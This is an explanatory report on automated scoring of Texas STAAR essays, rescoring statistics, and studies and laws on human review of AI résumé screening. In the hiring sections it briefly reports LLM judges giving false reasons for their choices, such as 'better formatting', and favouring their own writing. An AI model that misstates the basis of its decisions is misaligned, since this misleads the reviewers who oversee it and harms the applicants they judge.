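Each reading test has two short answers and an essay worth 10 points. When people score an essay, two readers each give up to three points for ideas and up to two for conventions such as spelling and grammar, and the state adds up their scores. The engine copies this arrangement by using two statistical models for each trait. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that the engine learns from field-test answers that people have already scored. Soon after the real test, Cambium Assessment, which makes the engine, retrains it on some of the new answers and runs it again on all of them.

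In spring 2024, pupils wrote about 9.7 million answers, and people scored 28.2 percent of them. According to the Texas Education Agency's technical report on Cambium's scoring engine, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, about 10 percent of all answers went to human scorers at random, and about 16 percent went to them because the engine had low confidence in its score, a form of confidence routing. The other 2 percent or so were unusual in some way. The human scorers did not see the engine's score, and their own score became final.

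About 10 percent of essays got an automatic zero without going to a reader, mostly because they had fewer than nine words or consisted largely of text copied from the test. Most of these zeros are probably right, but the random sample did not include them.

The random sample can be used to compare the engine with human readers on ordinary answers. Each essay figure below compares one reader with another reader or with one of the engine's models, averaged over eight questions and both traits.

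| | Two people gave the same score | Engine and person gave the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, random sample | 85% | 87% |
| Short answers, low confidence | 79% | 73% |
| Essays, random sample | 67% | 69% |
| Essays, low confidence | 55% | 54% |

On the random sample, the engine matched human readers about as often as they matched each other. The comparison slightly favours the engine, because Cambium had used about a quarter of these short answers and a seventh of the essays to retrain it. The engine matched readers much less often on answers it scored with low confidence. These answers were harder for people too, and two readers gave different scores for a trait on nearly half of the low-confidence essays.

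### Requests for another score

Many educators distrusted the engine from the start. According to the teachers' union Texas AFT, roughly eight in ten written answers on the English II exam got zero points in the engine's first round, in December 2023, compared with about a quarter the previous spring. Officials replied that many students who take the test in winter have failed it before. That could explain much of the rise, but districts began asking for rescores.

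Districts made 2,758 rescoring requests on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The increase from 2024 to 2025 may look larger than it was. According to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), Dallas alone asked for a review of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, so the state's figure for that year must count something narrower. In 2026, human scorers raised more than 13,300 reading scores, about twice as many as the year before. The engine had given 58 percent of the original scores and human scorers the other 42 percent.

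Both sides in the dispute misuse these numbers. State officials correctly stress that the 13,300 raised scores are a tiny share of all tests, about 0.4 percent of the 3.2 million reading tests in 2026. But districts requested rescores for only about 2 percent of the tests, so using that share as an error rate assumes the rest were all scored correctly. Critics cite the share of submitted tests whose scores go up, which was 35 percent in Dallas in 2025. But Dallas chose which tests to submit, so this doesn't show how often the state gets a score wrong.

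### What the corrections can show

The engine gave 58 percent of the scores that people later raised, but it had also scored most of the answers. If people first scored 25 percent of the answers, a human score was about 2.2 times as likely to be raised later as an engine score (42/25 divided by 58/75). With the 2024 figure of 28.2 percent, the ratio is about 1.8.

This doesn't mean that people score worse than the engine. The engine had low confidence on more than half of the answers that people scored in 2024, and a second reader is more likely to disagree about those. The comparison also depends on how many human and engine scores the districts chose to have rescored. People had first given about 5,600 (42 percent) of the raised scores and the engine about 7,700 (58 percent). If half of the 64,489 requests concerned human scores, 17 percent of the requests about human scores and 24 percent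 of those about engine scores led to a higher score. If a quarter of the requests concerned human scores, the rates are 35 percent for people and 16 percent for the engine.

A rescore can also raise a score when no one has made a mistake. On the random sample of essays in 2024, the engine's final score for ideas (out of six) matched the readers' score 54 percent of the time on average. The engine and the readers gave nearly the same average scores, so the readers probably scored higher in about half of the remaining cases, or 23 percent of essays. The state never lowers a score after a requested rescore. If people rescored randomly chosen essays under this rule, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the scores would rise through ordinary disagreement.

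The requests did not do much better than that, raising about 29 percent of the scores in 2025 and 21 percent in 2026. The comparison is rough because the engine may have changed since 2024 and some requests may have concerned short answers. Still, districts should have done clearly better than chance if they had mostly picked essays with obviously wrong scores. Many probably picked tests for another reason, such as how close a pupil was to passing.

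A group of districts sued the state partly over the computer scoring and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'." That is true of any single essay, but thousands of rescores could show that the engine is too strict, if the state chose the essays at random and counted scores that fell as well as scores that rose.

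With random double scoring, the state would draw one sample of answers scored by the engine and another of answers scored by people, and give both to new readers who didn't know the first score. It could then calculate the disagreement rate for each group and see whether the new scores were higher or lower. Experienced scorers would have to settle the disagreements to determine which score was better. Texas already does much of this with its 10 percent random sample, which is better evidence about the engine than all the rescoring requests combined. Adding some of the automatic zeros to that sample would fill a gap. It would also help to report how many disagreements would move a pupil from failing to passing.

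Rescoring requests can still point to a fault that doesn't show up in an average. In 2025, scores rose on about 70 percent of the third-grade tests that districts submitted, compared with less than 30 percent of all submitted tests. Of the roughly 450 that Dallas submitted, 85 percent received higher scores, and nearly 40 percent gained four points or more out of 10. Districts presumably chose third-grade tests in much the same way as others, so something probably went wrong with the third-grade essay in particular. Rescoring a random sample of third-grade essays could show whether the fault affected pupils whose districts had not complained.

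The low scores on a later third-grade essay are weaker evidence about the computer scoring. *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* (Cave, 2026), written for a teachers' association, reports that about half of third-graders got zero on the essay in spring 2026 and none got 9 or 10 points. Cave questions the prompt and the rubric as well as the computer scoring, and she is probably right to consider causes other than the scoring engine. The automatic zeros from 2024, together with the zeros that human readers gave in the random sample, suggest that about four in ten third-graders got zero that year. The readers gave full marks for ideas to only 2 percent of the essays they scored.

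### Automatic rescoring near a boundary

STAAR sorts pupils into four performance levels, from "did not meet" to "masters". One point can decide whether a pupil has to take remedial lessons or can graduate, and the state rates schools from A to F partly by how many pupils reach each level. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically had people rescore the essay, at no charge, when a pupil is one point short of the next level. The agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a state law, House Bill 8, requires this from the 2027–28 school year and that the agency started early.

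The rule sends tests to human readers when a small scoring error can do the most harm, and no parent or school has to request the rescoring. KSAT reports that automatic rescoring affected 23 percent of the reading tests in grades 3 to 8 in Northside, a large San Antonio district.

Only pupils who score below a boundary have their essays read again. Suppose 1,000 pupils are one point short and the rescore lifts 200 of them to the next level. Some of the 200 had a first score that was too low, and others got a more generous reader. Nobody rescores the essays of pupils who reached the level because their first score was too high. Giving a child the benefit of the doubt seems fair, but the rule will also raise school ratings a little even if nobody writes any better, which makes ratings from 2026 harder to compare with earlier ones.

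One district responded by requesting rescores for pupils who were two points short of a score boundary. That makes sense for a district that wants better ratings, but if many districts did the same, the requests would mostly reflect where the boundaries are rather than where the scores are wrong.

### Who can afford to appeal

The $50 fee applies only when the score doesn't improve, so a district pays less if it picks tests that are likely to be scored higher. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests in 2026, and 34 percent received higher scores. The fees for unchanged scores would have cost the district about $168,000, or nearly $100 for every raised score. Dallas officials estimate that the requested and automatic rescores together improved the ratings of five schools. Across the state, the fees for unchanged scores would come to about $2.6 million.

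A small district can request fewer rescores. Alpine, with about 900 students, submitted 79 tests in 2025, and roughly 37 percent of the scores went up, leaving about $2,500 in fees for the rest. But a district has to decide in advance that the fees are worth risking, because the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events* requires a purchase order number with each request. Score changes made after a deadline also don't count towards school ratings.

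More than 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter systems requested rescores in 2026. North East, another San Antonio district, looked at several students' scores and decided that requests would not help its scores or ratings. Northside used a statistical model to choose schools, then submitted 60 tests from one school, and three of them reached a higher level. A student's chance of a rescore can therefore depend on whether the school is close to a better rating.

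Parents can also ask for a rescore, but the request has to go through the district. The principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, where most students come from low-income families, doubted that parents there would risk $50 on a rescore. In 2025 his district took that risk for them and submitted 59 of the school's tests. Rescoring raised 22 of the scores, and seven students who had failed their English exam received passing scores.

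The state also corrects some scores without being asked. In its annual review in 2026, content experts checked very short typed answers, such as a single word or number, and gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, about twice as many as gained from requested rescores. An official gave the example of a pupil who types "ferst" when the correct answer is "first". Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that none of these answers had gone through the scoring engine. The corrections raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts, and no district had to pay for them or file an appeal.

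### The cost of having people score everything

Agency officials estimate that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 to $20 million a year. That is about $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million reading tests. A state could reasonably decide to pay this for an exam that affects graduation, and it is much less than the $50 a district risks on one rescore.

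The benefit of spending the money is less clear. Even on the random sample, two readers gave an essay different scores for a trait about a third of the time, and 42 percent of the scores that went up in 2026 had originally come from human readers. Human scoring alone would not remove the disagreements behind many of the appeals. Spending part of the money on more readings near the boundaries and on larger random samples would probably help pupils more.

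The argument from speed is stronger. House Bill 8 also requires the state to return raw scores within two business days, according to *Across the Lawn* (2025), a newsletter from the advocacy group Raise Your Hand Texas. Few states could recruit and train enough readers to meet that deadline. But students whose scores are wrong don't benefit from the speed. In 2025, rescoring results came back weeks after the end of school, and some students spent that time believing they had failed.

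### The Massachusetts error

In 2025, about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the Massachusetts state test (MCAS) received the wrong score. The errors occurred in 145 districts. State officials blamed a temporary technical problem, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July while reviewing preliminary results. According to the newsletter ClassCloud, the teacher taught third grade at Reilly Elementary. A Lowell administrator then reread three essays and changed one score from zero to six out of seven. The contractor was Cognia, not Cambium, which made the Texas engine.

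People in Massachusetts reread 10 percent of the computer-scored essays in grades 3 to 8, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. If that check was random and covered all 750,000 essays, readers would have seen about 140 of the wrong scores among 75,000 essays. Even if they had disagreed with every one, their overall agreement with the computer would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. A rule that sent every difference of four points or more to a supervisor would have been much more likely to expose the fault.

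The teacher's report helped pupils far beyond Lowell, because Cognia rescored the affected essays and checked random batches of others. Pupils got the right score even if their own school had noticed nothing. In Texas, by contrast, a successful rescoring request changes only the score of the test that the district sent in.

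## Recruiters who follow a biased model's recommendations

In Texas, human scorers grade an essay without seeing the engine's score, but recruiters who use screening software usually see its recommendation before they decide. The University of Washington cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants only if the reviewers overrule the software when it is wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people overrule software that favours one race.

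### The Washington experiment

The researchers recruited people in the United States through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 528 of them. Each participant screened applicants for four jobs, drawn either from eight well-paid occupations, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, or from eight poorly paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher.

For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants for an interview. Four were equally qualified men, two of them white and the other two both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Their names and club memberships signalled their race. GPT-4o wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could pick four of similar quality for each occupation. The fifth applicant lacked the qualifications. Anyone who left him out had to take two applicants from one racial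 group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often the white applicants were in the majority.

Participants saw no advice for the first job. For the other three, they saw what looked like an AI's recommendations, which were neutral for one job, moderately biased for another and severely biased for the third, in random order. Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white applicant. Severely biased advice recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

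The researchers based the size of the moderate bias on three real LLMs, which favoured white applicants about three quarters of the time when matching résumés to the same job descriptions. They used these rates for some participants and reversed them for others, so that the model favoured non-white applicants just as often.

### Choices with and without advice

The table shows how often the advice favoured white applicants and how often participants then chose a white majority.

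| Advice | Well-paid jobs, advice | Well-paid jobs, participants | Low-paid jobs, advice | Low-paid jobs, participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for non-white applicants | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
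| Severe bias for non-white applicants | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Wilson and colleagues found that participants chose white and non-white applicants at roughly equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. With moderately biased advice, their choices did not differ significantly from the model's. They followed the severely biased model about 90 percent of the time for well-paid jobs and about 85 percent for low-paid ones.

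Severely biased advice is 50 points away from an even split. Participants' choices ended up about 40 points away for well-paid jobs and 35 for low-paid ones, so human review removed between a fifth and a third of the bias. For well-paid jobs, it removed none of the moderate bias, which is the kind the researchers had found in real models.

Participants with a low opinion of the advice were often still influenced by it. When severely biased advice favoured non-white applicants for well-paid jobs, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor became about 45 points less likely to choose a white majority than without advice. Among those who called the advice unimportant, severe bias that fitted a stereotype, such as favouring white men for well-paid jobs, shifted choices by only 4 points on average, compared with 49 points when the bias ran against the stereotype. People may notice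 a bias more easily if they already expect it, though this part of the analysis was exploratory.

### Taking an implicit association test first

About half of the participants took an implicit association test before screening anyone, and the rest took it afterwards. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. If someone is quicker when white faces share a key with high-status words than when Black faces do, that is supposed to be a sign that they unconsciously associate being white with having high status. Some employers use the test in bias training.

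The University of Washington announced that bias dropped 13 percent when participants began with the test, but the paper's evidence is weaker. Taking the test first affected choices differently for well-paid and low-paid jobs. This overall difference was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons were. The 13 percent figure comes from a nonsignificant increase in the preference for Black applicants for well-paid jobs. The figure for Hispanic applicants was similar. In the comparison with Asian applicants, choices became less stereotypical mainly because participants chose fewer Asian men for low-paid jobs, a change that would not help Asian men applying for those jobs.

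Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices. If the effect is real, it may come from being reminded of stereotypes, and a simpler reminder might work as well. The paper also reports no significant evidence that taking the test made people less likely to follow the model. Employers therefore have little reason to treat the test as protection against biased software.

### What the experiment leaves open

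Wilson and colleagues conclude that human review, as employers currently use it, can't effectively reduce AI bias in résumé screening. The result is a strong argument against assuming that people will correct a model just because they can.

However, the experiment's design made it easy to follow the model's advice. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following it, and those with no preference could sensibly use it to break the tie. The model never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the experiment can't show how often people would have followed it towards a clearly worse choice. Each participant also saw the severely biased model only once, and a single recommendation of two white men gives little reason to suspect bias.

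The participants were online volunteers who earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes, the advice was simulated, and no real jobs were at stake. The researchers excluded the 15 percent of trials in which participants chose the unqualified applicant. Recruiters who have to answer for a bad hire might read more carefully, though perhaps not when they have 300 applications to get through.

Trained recruiters could do better than these participants. Hiring experience made no detectable difference in the experiment, but participants most often reported having "a small amount" of it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had help from a good AI. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Experience may therefore not be enough unless recruiters also have a reason to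 stay alert.

Recruiters could also make their own choice before seeing the model's, which is the usual remedy for anchoring in annotators. Wilson and colleagues did not test this. It would probably help, but recruiters would have to read every résumé, and most employers buy screening software to avoid that.

No one in the experiment was told how often the model was wrong, either. An error rate alone might not help much, because a recruiter who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong still doesn't know which one. A warning that the model favours white applicants for management jobs would be more useful. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 study, with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on an AI's recommendations once they noticed the bias.

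### Gender balance at a Danish job portal

Evidence from professional recruiters at work is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or ignore. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

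The researchers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women in the database by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance of being contacted, and a ratio below 1 means that women had a lower chance.

| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top picks, with no recruiter involved | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |
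| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – found in their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together produce the fairest results. The comparison between 0.85 and 0.81 only weakly supports this, because the recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The ratio for the algorithm's own top picks was 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters used the list and, going by the overall average, about 0.68 for the others. The two groups of vacancies therefore probably differed from the start, which could explain much of the gap.

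The finding that recruiters improved on the algorithm's list is more convincing. For the same vacancies, the ratio rose from 0.71 for the algorithm's top picks to 0.79 for the people recruiters chose from its list. But in the Washington experiment, reviewers reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly.

The two tasks differed in ways that might explain this. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters. They typically contact about 20 people per vacancy, so they still have to choose from the list of 100, and they can also search for others. The balance was also better among candidates who got closer attention. Among those on the list, the ratio was 0.65 for candidates recruiters saw, 0.74 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.79 for those they contacted. An employer that wants human review to work might therefore do better to give recruiters a long list without names than a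 short one with a recommendation next to each name.

The ratio compares the candidates with everyone in the database, not with people qualified for the vacancy. A ratio below 1 may partly reflect the number of vacancies in fields such as construction, where most CVs come from men. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired.

### How much control recruiters think they have

Recruiters who don't notice that they are following a model have no reason to check its recommendations more closely. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals in late 2025 about their use of generative AI. Most felt that they alone made the hiring decisions, and one said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?"

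Their descriptions of their work often suggested otherwise. One recruiter used an AI tool for the first screening and said she didn't necessarily have to double-check whom it filtered out. Another said she could "almost blindly" pass on the 15 percent of candidates that an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent followed her instructions. But she could be responsible for a decision without having examined it, and feeling responsible didn't help the applicants the agent turned away.

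AI also influenced decisions before recruiters had anything to approve. Recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise interviews for the hiring manager. One said that people very rarely checked a summary against the transcript. A manager who reads only the summary, however carefully, may never learn about a good answer that the AI left out.

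The interviews also suggest that human judgment may become less reliable as AI use grows. Many recruiters had stopped trusting polished applications because they suspected AI had written them, and some relied instead on "gut instinct" or "vibe checks". Surati and colleagues warn that this could bring back the biases that recruiters hope AI will remove. They also describe a loss of skill, especially among junior recruiters, who may never learn to assess applicants without the software.

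The researchers recruited a small sample from 560 invitations and chose people who already used generative AI. They also didn't watch anyone work, so they can't say how often the recruiters accepted a bad recommendation. But the interviews are a good reason to ask how many recommendations an employer's recruiters overrule before accepting its assurance that they are in charge.

### What an audit finds that a reviewer can't

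A recruiter who reads one résumé, like a teacher who reads one student's feedback, can't see how the model would have treated the same person if they had been described differently. An auditor can find out by submitting two versions of the résumé and comparing the scores.

This is how Xu and colleagues measured LLM judges' preference for their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were in wide use and had LLMs rewrite only the opening summary. Each judge then saw two summaries of the same career, one by a person and one by itself, and picked the stronger. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the writing, the bias was between 67 and 82 percent for the major models. These figures are differences between two selection rates. If a judge picks its own summary with probability *p*, the bias is

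*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

so a bias of 82 percent means that the judge picked its own summary 91 percent of the time.

This preference produced the 23 to 60 percent advantage in simulated shortlisting mentioned earlier, which was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. However, the judges saw only the summaries. They would probably show less bias if they saw the whole résumé, because most of the text would be identical.

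A recruiter who checked such a shortlist would find well-written résumés from qualified people and might see no reason to object. A recruiter who distrusts polished writing would have the opposite bias, which might sometimes cancel out the model's but would not help people the model had already screened out. An audit can also test remedies. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 percent.

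Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether an LLM picks the better-qualified applicant when there clearly is one. They started from 186 real job advertisements and had LLMs write a résumé that met every requirement. They made a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding qualifications that the employer preferred. The LLM being tested could choose either résumé or declare a tie. In other pairs, the applicants had the same qualifications and differed only in wording and in signs of race and gender, so a tie was the right answer.

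The table gives results for five of the nine judges. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Judge | Chose the better applicant, one qualification apart | Chose the better applicant, three apart | Recognised a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 92% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 18% |

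The better models' failures were milder than these figures suggest. Claude Sonnet 4 declared a tie in 93 percent of the pairs it got wrong, so it chose the weaker applicant in fewer than one in a hundred of all pairs. But many employers use software that must rank everyone, which would have to break those ties somehow. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, chose the weaker applicant in about two thirds of its errors.

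Applicants whose qualifications differ only slightly are probably common in real hiring. The judges' share of correct choices was also 9 points lower on average on real résumés, which the researchers took from a Reddit forum and altered in the same way. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

When the judges should have declared a tie but didn't, some gave a false reason for their choice, such as "better formatting", although the two résumés had similar formatting. A recruiter who saw only the winning résumé could not have known that this was false.

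The direction of the bias is also hard to guess. When the résumés stated race and gender openly, the judges wrongly preferred white men in 14 percent of the equal pairs, compared with an average of 24 percent for the other groups. The models on which Wilson and colleagues based their moderate bias had favoured white men. A recruiter who had learned to watch for discrimination against Black applicants would therefore look for the wrong error with some of the newer judges, so employers need to test the particular model they use.

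### Why hiring has no reference label

Castleman and colleagues had to construct their pairs because hiring has no good equivalent of a teacher's grade or a physician's judgment. An employer wants to know how well each applicant would do the job, but it can observe this only for the people it hires.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, hires 50 people and finds after a year that 40 of them are doing well. It knows that it made ten mistakes, but it can't tell from its records whether 20 or 300 of the 950 people it rejected would have done well. The employer may eventually find out that an LLM judge wrongly favoured an applicant, but it will almost never find out that the judge wrongly rejected one.

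Researchers therefore often use recruiters' past decisions as the reference label. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared LLMs with Match Score, a product of their employer, Eightfold. They used about 10,000 real applications and counted candidates as successful if, for example, they got an on-site interview, an offer or the job. Match Score ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the best LLMs.

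These figures show how well each system predicted what employers did, not who would have been good at the job. Match Score had an advantage because the company had trained it on earlier hiring data. If the recruiters also saw its scores while deciding, their deference alone would make it look accurate. The problem is worse if the recruiters were biased, because a fair system would disagree with them more often and so seem less accurate.

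Auditors can compare groups' selection rates without knowing who would have been good at the job. They divide the rate of the least successful group by that of the most successful group, and US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In Anzenberg and colleagues' data, GPT-4o favoured men and women at almost the same rate, with a ratio of 0.997, but the ratio across racial groups was only 0.774. An auditor who checked only gender would have missed the racial gap. A low ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination, because it can't show whether the groups' qualifications differed.

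An employer could also interview a small random sample of the applicants its LLM judge rejected, without telling the interviewers which ones they were. Interviews predict performance imperfectly, but if the interviewers liked many of the rejected applicants, the employer would at least learn that it was losing good people. This would cost far less than interviewing everyone.

### Mobley v. Workday

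In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. According to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), he alleges that Workday's screening tools repeatedly filtered him out because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, and that he was turned down for more than 100 positions. Other applicants have since joined the case. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

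Workday denies Mobley's claims. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that the tools look only at job qualifications and that Workday's customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". The Washington experiment and the interviews with recruiters make the second claim less reassuring, because a recruiter with full control can still do what the software suggests. But neither study shows that Workday's tools are biased or that any recruiter deferred to them in Mobley's case.

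The main rulings so far have decided which claims can go ahead, based on whether the allegations would break the law if they were true. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, since they had allegedly handed over part of their screening to it. Federal discrimination law can treat an employer's agent as an employer. She also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, and she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group.

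On May 16, 2025, Lin conditionally certified a group claim for age discrimination. This let other applicants receive notice of the case and join it, and more than 15,000 have joined. The certification was not a finding that the software had discriminated against them.

In the latest ruling, on June 22, 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's request to dismiss parts of the revised complaint. The law firm Duane Morris explains in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the claims under California law can proceed because the applicants allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Lin also allowed a disability claim alleging that the software uses indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed one applicant's new claim of racial discrimination because the applicant had not asked for permission to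 add it. The lawyer Jerry Maatman points out in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that the order is not a final ruling on the merits.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse to certify other groups, which it said could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also argues that the case concerns three separate features, which two companies built and trained on different data. It says each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. If so, an audit of the software at one employer might reveal little about how it treated applicants at another.

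## Laws that require a human reviewer

Workday's defence in the Mobley case is that its customers, not its software, decide whom to hire. Several laws now draw a similar line, allowing software to score or recommend as long as a person controls the decision. Whether such a law protects anyone depends on what it requires the reviewer to do.

### Reasons for requiring a person

Lawmakers mostly want a reviewer for quality control. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes the European Commission's claim that human oversight, together with other measures, is "strictly necessary" to limit AI's risks to safety and fundamental rights. Reviewers can't serve this purpose if they can't spot the software's mistakes.

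People also want someone to answer for the decision. A patient can report a physician to a medical board, but not an LLM judge. A reviewer can be held responsible even if they catch few errors. But a law could also hold the employer or hospital responsible without requiring a reviewer. That may be fairer, since a recruiter who has thirty seconds for each rejection can hardly be blamed for a bias in the vendor's model.

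A person who loses out may want to contest the decision, for example by explaining that a two-year gap in her CV was for cancer treatment. She needs somebody who will listen and has the power to change the result. This reason for requiring a human reviewer depends partly on catching errors, but the reviewer's task is easier than quality control because the applicant points out the mistake herself and may bring information the software was never given.

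Some cases are too unusual for any general rule. Green draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who described a paradox in the work of teachers, judges and social workers. They have to treat everyone alike by following rules, but also respond to each person's circumstances. Green argues that algorithms can only do the first. That fits the statistical risk scores he mostly wrote about better than it fits LLMs, because an LLM judge can read an explanation of a CV gap and take it into account. But the LLM may give the explanation the wrong weight, so this reason for requiring a reviewer depends entirely on the reviewer noticing such errors.

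Finally, some people believe they are owed a human decision in certain cases. The British students who would feel cheated by machine marking made this argument, and Green cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Neither better software nor evidence that reviewers miss errors would resolve this complaint. People disagree about whether it justifies a legal right. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but thinks individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics or context.

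If reviewers are poor at catching errors, quality control and the handling of unusual cases are weak reasons for requiring them. The right to contest a decision and the claim to human attention are stronger reasons, but only if the reviewer reads the case.

### What four laws require

| Law | Decisions covered | The person's role | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk uses, including exam marking, admissions and recruitment | Oversees the system while it is in use | December 2027 for these uses |
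| Colorado SB 26-189 | Access to education, jobs and several other services | Reconsiders an unfavourable decision on request | January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Corroborates the system's output | July 2027 |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions on whether care is medically necessary | Makes the decision | January 2025 |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly a rule about design. It requires the developer of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

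In education, the high-risk list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes or decide admissions. In employment, it includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or influence promotion and dismissal. An LLM that marks exams or ranks résumés would therefore normally count as high-risk. The list covers health care less completely. It includes systems that triage emergency patients, for example, but an LLM judge that checks a clinic's chatbot would probably fall outside it.

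Article 14 does not require a person to review every decision. The act requires two people to confirm each match for some kinds of biometric identification, but it has no such rule for essays or job applications. A school might well comply by appointing a well-trained overseer who checks a few dozen of 5,000 marks. The other pupils would benefit only if this oversight led the school to correct the system.

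These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, which include education and employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. European applicants and pupils can still rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

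Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, lets a person affected by a decision ask for a human review. The act covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This is much broader than a rule about "solely" automated decisions, because an employer can't avoid it just by having a recruiter approve the ranking.

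An employer has to tell applicants that it uses such software. If the decision is unfavourable, the employer must explain it and the software's role in it within 30 days. The applicant can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for "meaningful human review". Applicants cannot correct scores or predictions themselves, so if a wrong date of employment led to a low score, they can correct the date but can only ask a reviewer to reconsider the score.

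For a review to be meaningful under the act, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the principal factors behind its output.

That last requirement will be hard to meet with an LLM judge because, as Castleman and colleagues found, the reason a judge gives for its choice can be false. An employer could pass on a false reason in good faith, and the reviewer would then check a factor that had not determined the choice.

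The biggest loophole is that the employer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose it rejects 20,000 applicants a year, one in 20 asks for a review, and each review takes 15 minutes. The reviews would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. A large company could easily afford this, but it might still argue that the cost was unreasonable for a low-paid job.

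Draft rules from August 2026 would narrow the loophole. According to the law firm Seyfarth, they list factors for judging what is commercially reasonable and create a presumption in favour of review in some cases. Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be independent of the person who made the original decision, not work under that person, and be able to do the review without the software's help. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) invited comments on the draft until October 26, so the final wording may differ.

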